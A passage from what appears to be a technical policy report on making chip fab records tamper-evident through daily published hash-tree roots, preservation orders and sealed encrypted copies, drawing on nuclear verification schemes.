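Philippe and colleagues developed their scheme for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would serve as a target list. North Korea would first publish only the root of a tree, then reveal the sites one by one as negotiations progressed. Each entry could have layers, so that a site's type became public before its inventory. A fab could also reveal the number of wafers in a lot while keeping the recipe and customer hidden in a deeper layer.

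The tree has 151,200 entries, one for every point on a grid covering North Korea, although experts expect only 100 to 200 sites. The other entries are commitments that there is nothing at those points. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the location, and North Korea could prove whether the tree listed a site there.

An ordinary tree proves only that a record is present. A fab could use the grid idea by reserving an entry for every wafer code on its blank-wafer supplier's list and recording there whether the wafer became a product, a test wafer or scrap. An examiner could then pick any code and see how the fab accounted for that wafer at the time.

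*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends this approach by combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a state prove a statement about data without revealing the data. A fab with a production quota might use such a proof to show that the output in its committed records stayed within the quota.

### What to commit to, and how soon

A fab should commit to the records that an examiner would compare with each other, and not just to the log.

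| Record | What to include | When to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Lot histories | Wafer numbers, product code, tool, step, event time and entry time for each move | Every day, while the lot is still on the line |
| Tool counters | Reading, tool and module serial numbers | Every day, and before any reset or replacement |
| Purchases | Invoices, delivery notes and stock counts | On the day of the delivery or count |
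| Service records | The vendor's report, including any counter reading | On the day of the visit |
| Trace data | A hash of each run's raw file | At the end of the run |
| Background information | Product codes, recipes and the retention schedule | Whenever they change |

This method can't detect edits made between an event and its commitment, because the fab hashes the edited version. For example, in their study of the Norwegian reactor, Reistad and colleagues published the hash of a file with one week of radiation readings from early 2010. An analyst can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file since the researchers accessed it in July 2021, but not to rule out an edit in the 11 years before that.

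If a fab committed only to finished lots, a forger would have less time to alter records, but still enough to be useful. In the earlier balance example, the fab had about 12,000 wafers on the line and started 5,000 a month, so a wafer took about 2.4 months to finish. Someone could decide to hide a lot at any time in those months and remove its history before the commitment. With daily commitments, the forger has to make that decision on the lot's first day. After that, the published roots cover the record of the lot entering the line, so the fab has to account for where it went.

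Haber and Stornetta call a document tamper-unpredictable if nobody knows, when it is created, whether it will later be incriminating or how someone would need to alter it. Many fab records are like this. A fab that had committed to its records every day before October 2022 could not have known which lots the new export controls would make sensitive. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash each day's documents into a daily log and timestamp only the log, which would also reveal whether the company later destroyed any of the documents.

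Committing records every minute is technically possible, as the web logs show, but once a day is probably often enough for most fab records. A wafer lot takes weeks to finish, and few people could learn of an inspection and rewrite the records in several systems before that day's commitment. Tool counters about to be reset are an exception, because the old reading may disappear within seconds.

When the fab makes an ordinary correction, the next root should cover both the new value and the old one, which the MES normally keeps. If the network fails, the fab should still publish a root on schedule and add the late records to the next one. Otherwise it could claim an outage to avoid publishing a root whenever the records were inconvenient. Philippe and colleagues suggest signing each commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which binds the signer to the whole series.

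The fab also has to keep the exact file it hashed, because converting an archive to a new format changes its hash even if every number stays the same. Whoever upgrades the MES should therefore keep the old export and commit to the new one separately.

### Preservation orders, longer retention and sealed copies

Commitments don't prevent the loss of records, and a hash is of little use once the file is deleted. Reistad and colleagues found a shelf of the reactor's paper charts labeled for disposal after five years. A fab could publish a perfect series of roots and still delete the underlying records on a similar schedule.

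A preservation order from a court, regulator or treaty body forbids the fab to delete certain records. It should name the systems it covers, because a general instruction to keep everything may not reach the engineer who runs the deletion jobs or the toolmaker whose software overwrites old logs. Even a short delay in serving the order can matter. In the earlier example, an order served on the day the examiner arrived would have saved the first lot histories from 2022 one day before they were due to be deleted.

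The examiner should hash the files on the day an order takes effect, because the order itself doesn't reveal edits. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a terabyte takes about 33 minutes. That is practical for lot histories, but a petabyte of trace data would take one machine more than three weeks.

Longer retention is expensive mainly for trace data. A cheaper option is to hash the data from every run, then use a public random number to choose 2% of the runs to keep in full. This would take about 22 terabytes of storage a year. Because the runs are chosen after the data is hashed, the fab can't prepare good data for only those runs.

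Crosby and Wallach describe a way to delete records under an agreed rule and prove that the deletions followed it. In one test, deleting 98% of the events shrank the tree to 2.3% of its original size. But if the rule depended on the product code, the proof would not expose a forger who had relabelled AI wafers to get their records deleted early.

A sealed copy held outside the fab protects against both edits and deletion. Haber and Stornetta considered such a digital safe-deposit box and listed its faults: the holder can read the documents, large files are expensive to send and store, the holder may lose or damage them, and it may collude with the client. Encrypting the copy stops the holder from reading it, but the fab could then claim to have lost the key. The fab could split the key among several parties, so that no single party could read the copy or block access to it.

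| Measure | Reveals a later edit? | Can the fab still destroy the record? | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order | No, unless someone hashes the files | Yes, by breaking the order | A court, regulator or treaty body |
| Longer retention | No | Yes | The fab |
| Encrypted copy held elsewhere | Yes, if the holder is honest | Only if it can block the key | The fab, the holder and anyone with part of the key |
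| Published roots | Yes, if the original file survives | Yes, but the roots may show that it existed | The fab |

Toolmakers are well placed to hold service reports and counter readings, which they often have already, but they are a poor choice for lot histories because they also sell to the fab's competitors. Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral third-party authorities for verifying chip production, and one of these could hold the encrypted copies. It is probably best to publish roots for all records and send encrypted copies of only the lot histories, counter readings and invoices, which are small enough to store cheaply.

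### Who would have to agree

A fab can start publishing roots without anyone's permission, which is a large advantage while there is no treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could similarly act alone. The state would commit to a declaration about its missile silos, let public random numbers choose which ones to show empty, and rely on satellites for confirmation. An honest fab has its own reason to publish roots, because they could help clear it of a later accusation.

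Opening the records is harder to agree on, because customers' contracts may forbid the fab to show an inspector the records of their lots. Even an identifier can be sensitive. Huntley, describing a draft SEMI standard for tracing chips, writes that the ID passed along the supply chain should not reveal the lot number or how many devices a company shipped. Access to manufacturing data would depend on separate business relationships and confidentiality agreements. An ECID that contains the lot and wafer number reveals more than the draft would allow, which is another reason to publish only the root.

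Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also want to check the hash function. Philippe and colleagues note that each party could propose one it trusts, and that the two can be combined so that the result stays secure if either one does. The parties would still have to agree on record formats, a publication schedule and who could demand to see which lots. A fab that expects to cheat may refuse to take part, so a voluntary system would mostly protect the records of fabs with less to hide. Buyers could put some pressure on fabs to join by refusing chips whose IDs were not in a published tree, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates, but that would not affect chips that a government kept for itself.

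### False records with genuine fingerprints

A commitment can show that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user of their system could insert garbage, which the system would then preserve. If a fab left wafers out of its log from the start, the published root will match the false log.

This kind of falsification is also harder when several companies commit to their records. Suppose the fab, its blank-wafer supplier and its laser vendor each publish a root every day from January 2027, and an examiner opens all three sets of records in 2031. The fab can't have adjusted its March 2027 log after seeing the laser vendor's April bill, because it had already committed to the log. A government that wanted the three sets of records to agree would have needed the supplier's and the vendor's help in March 2027, not after the inspection began.
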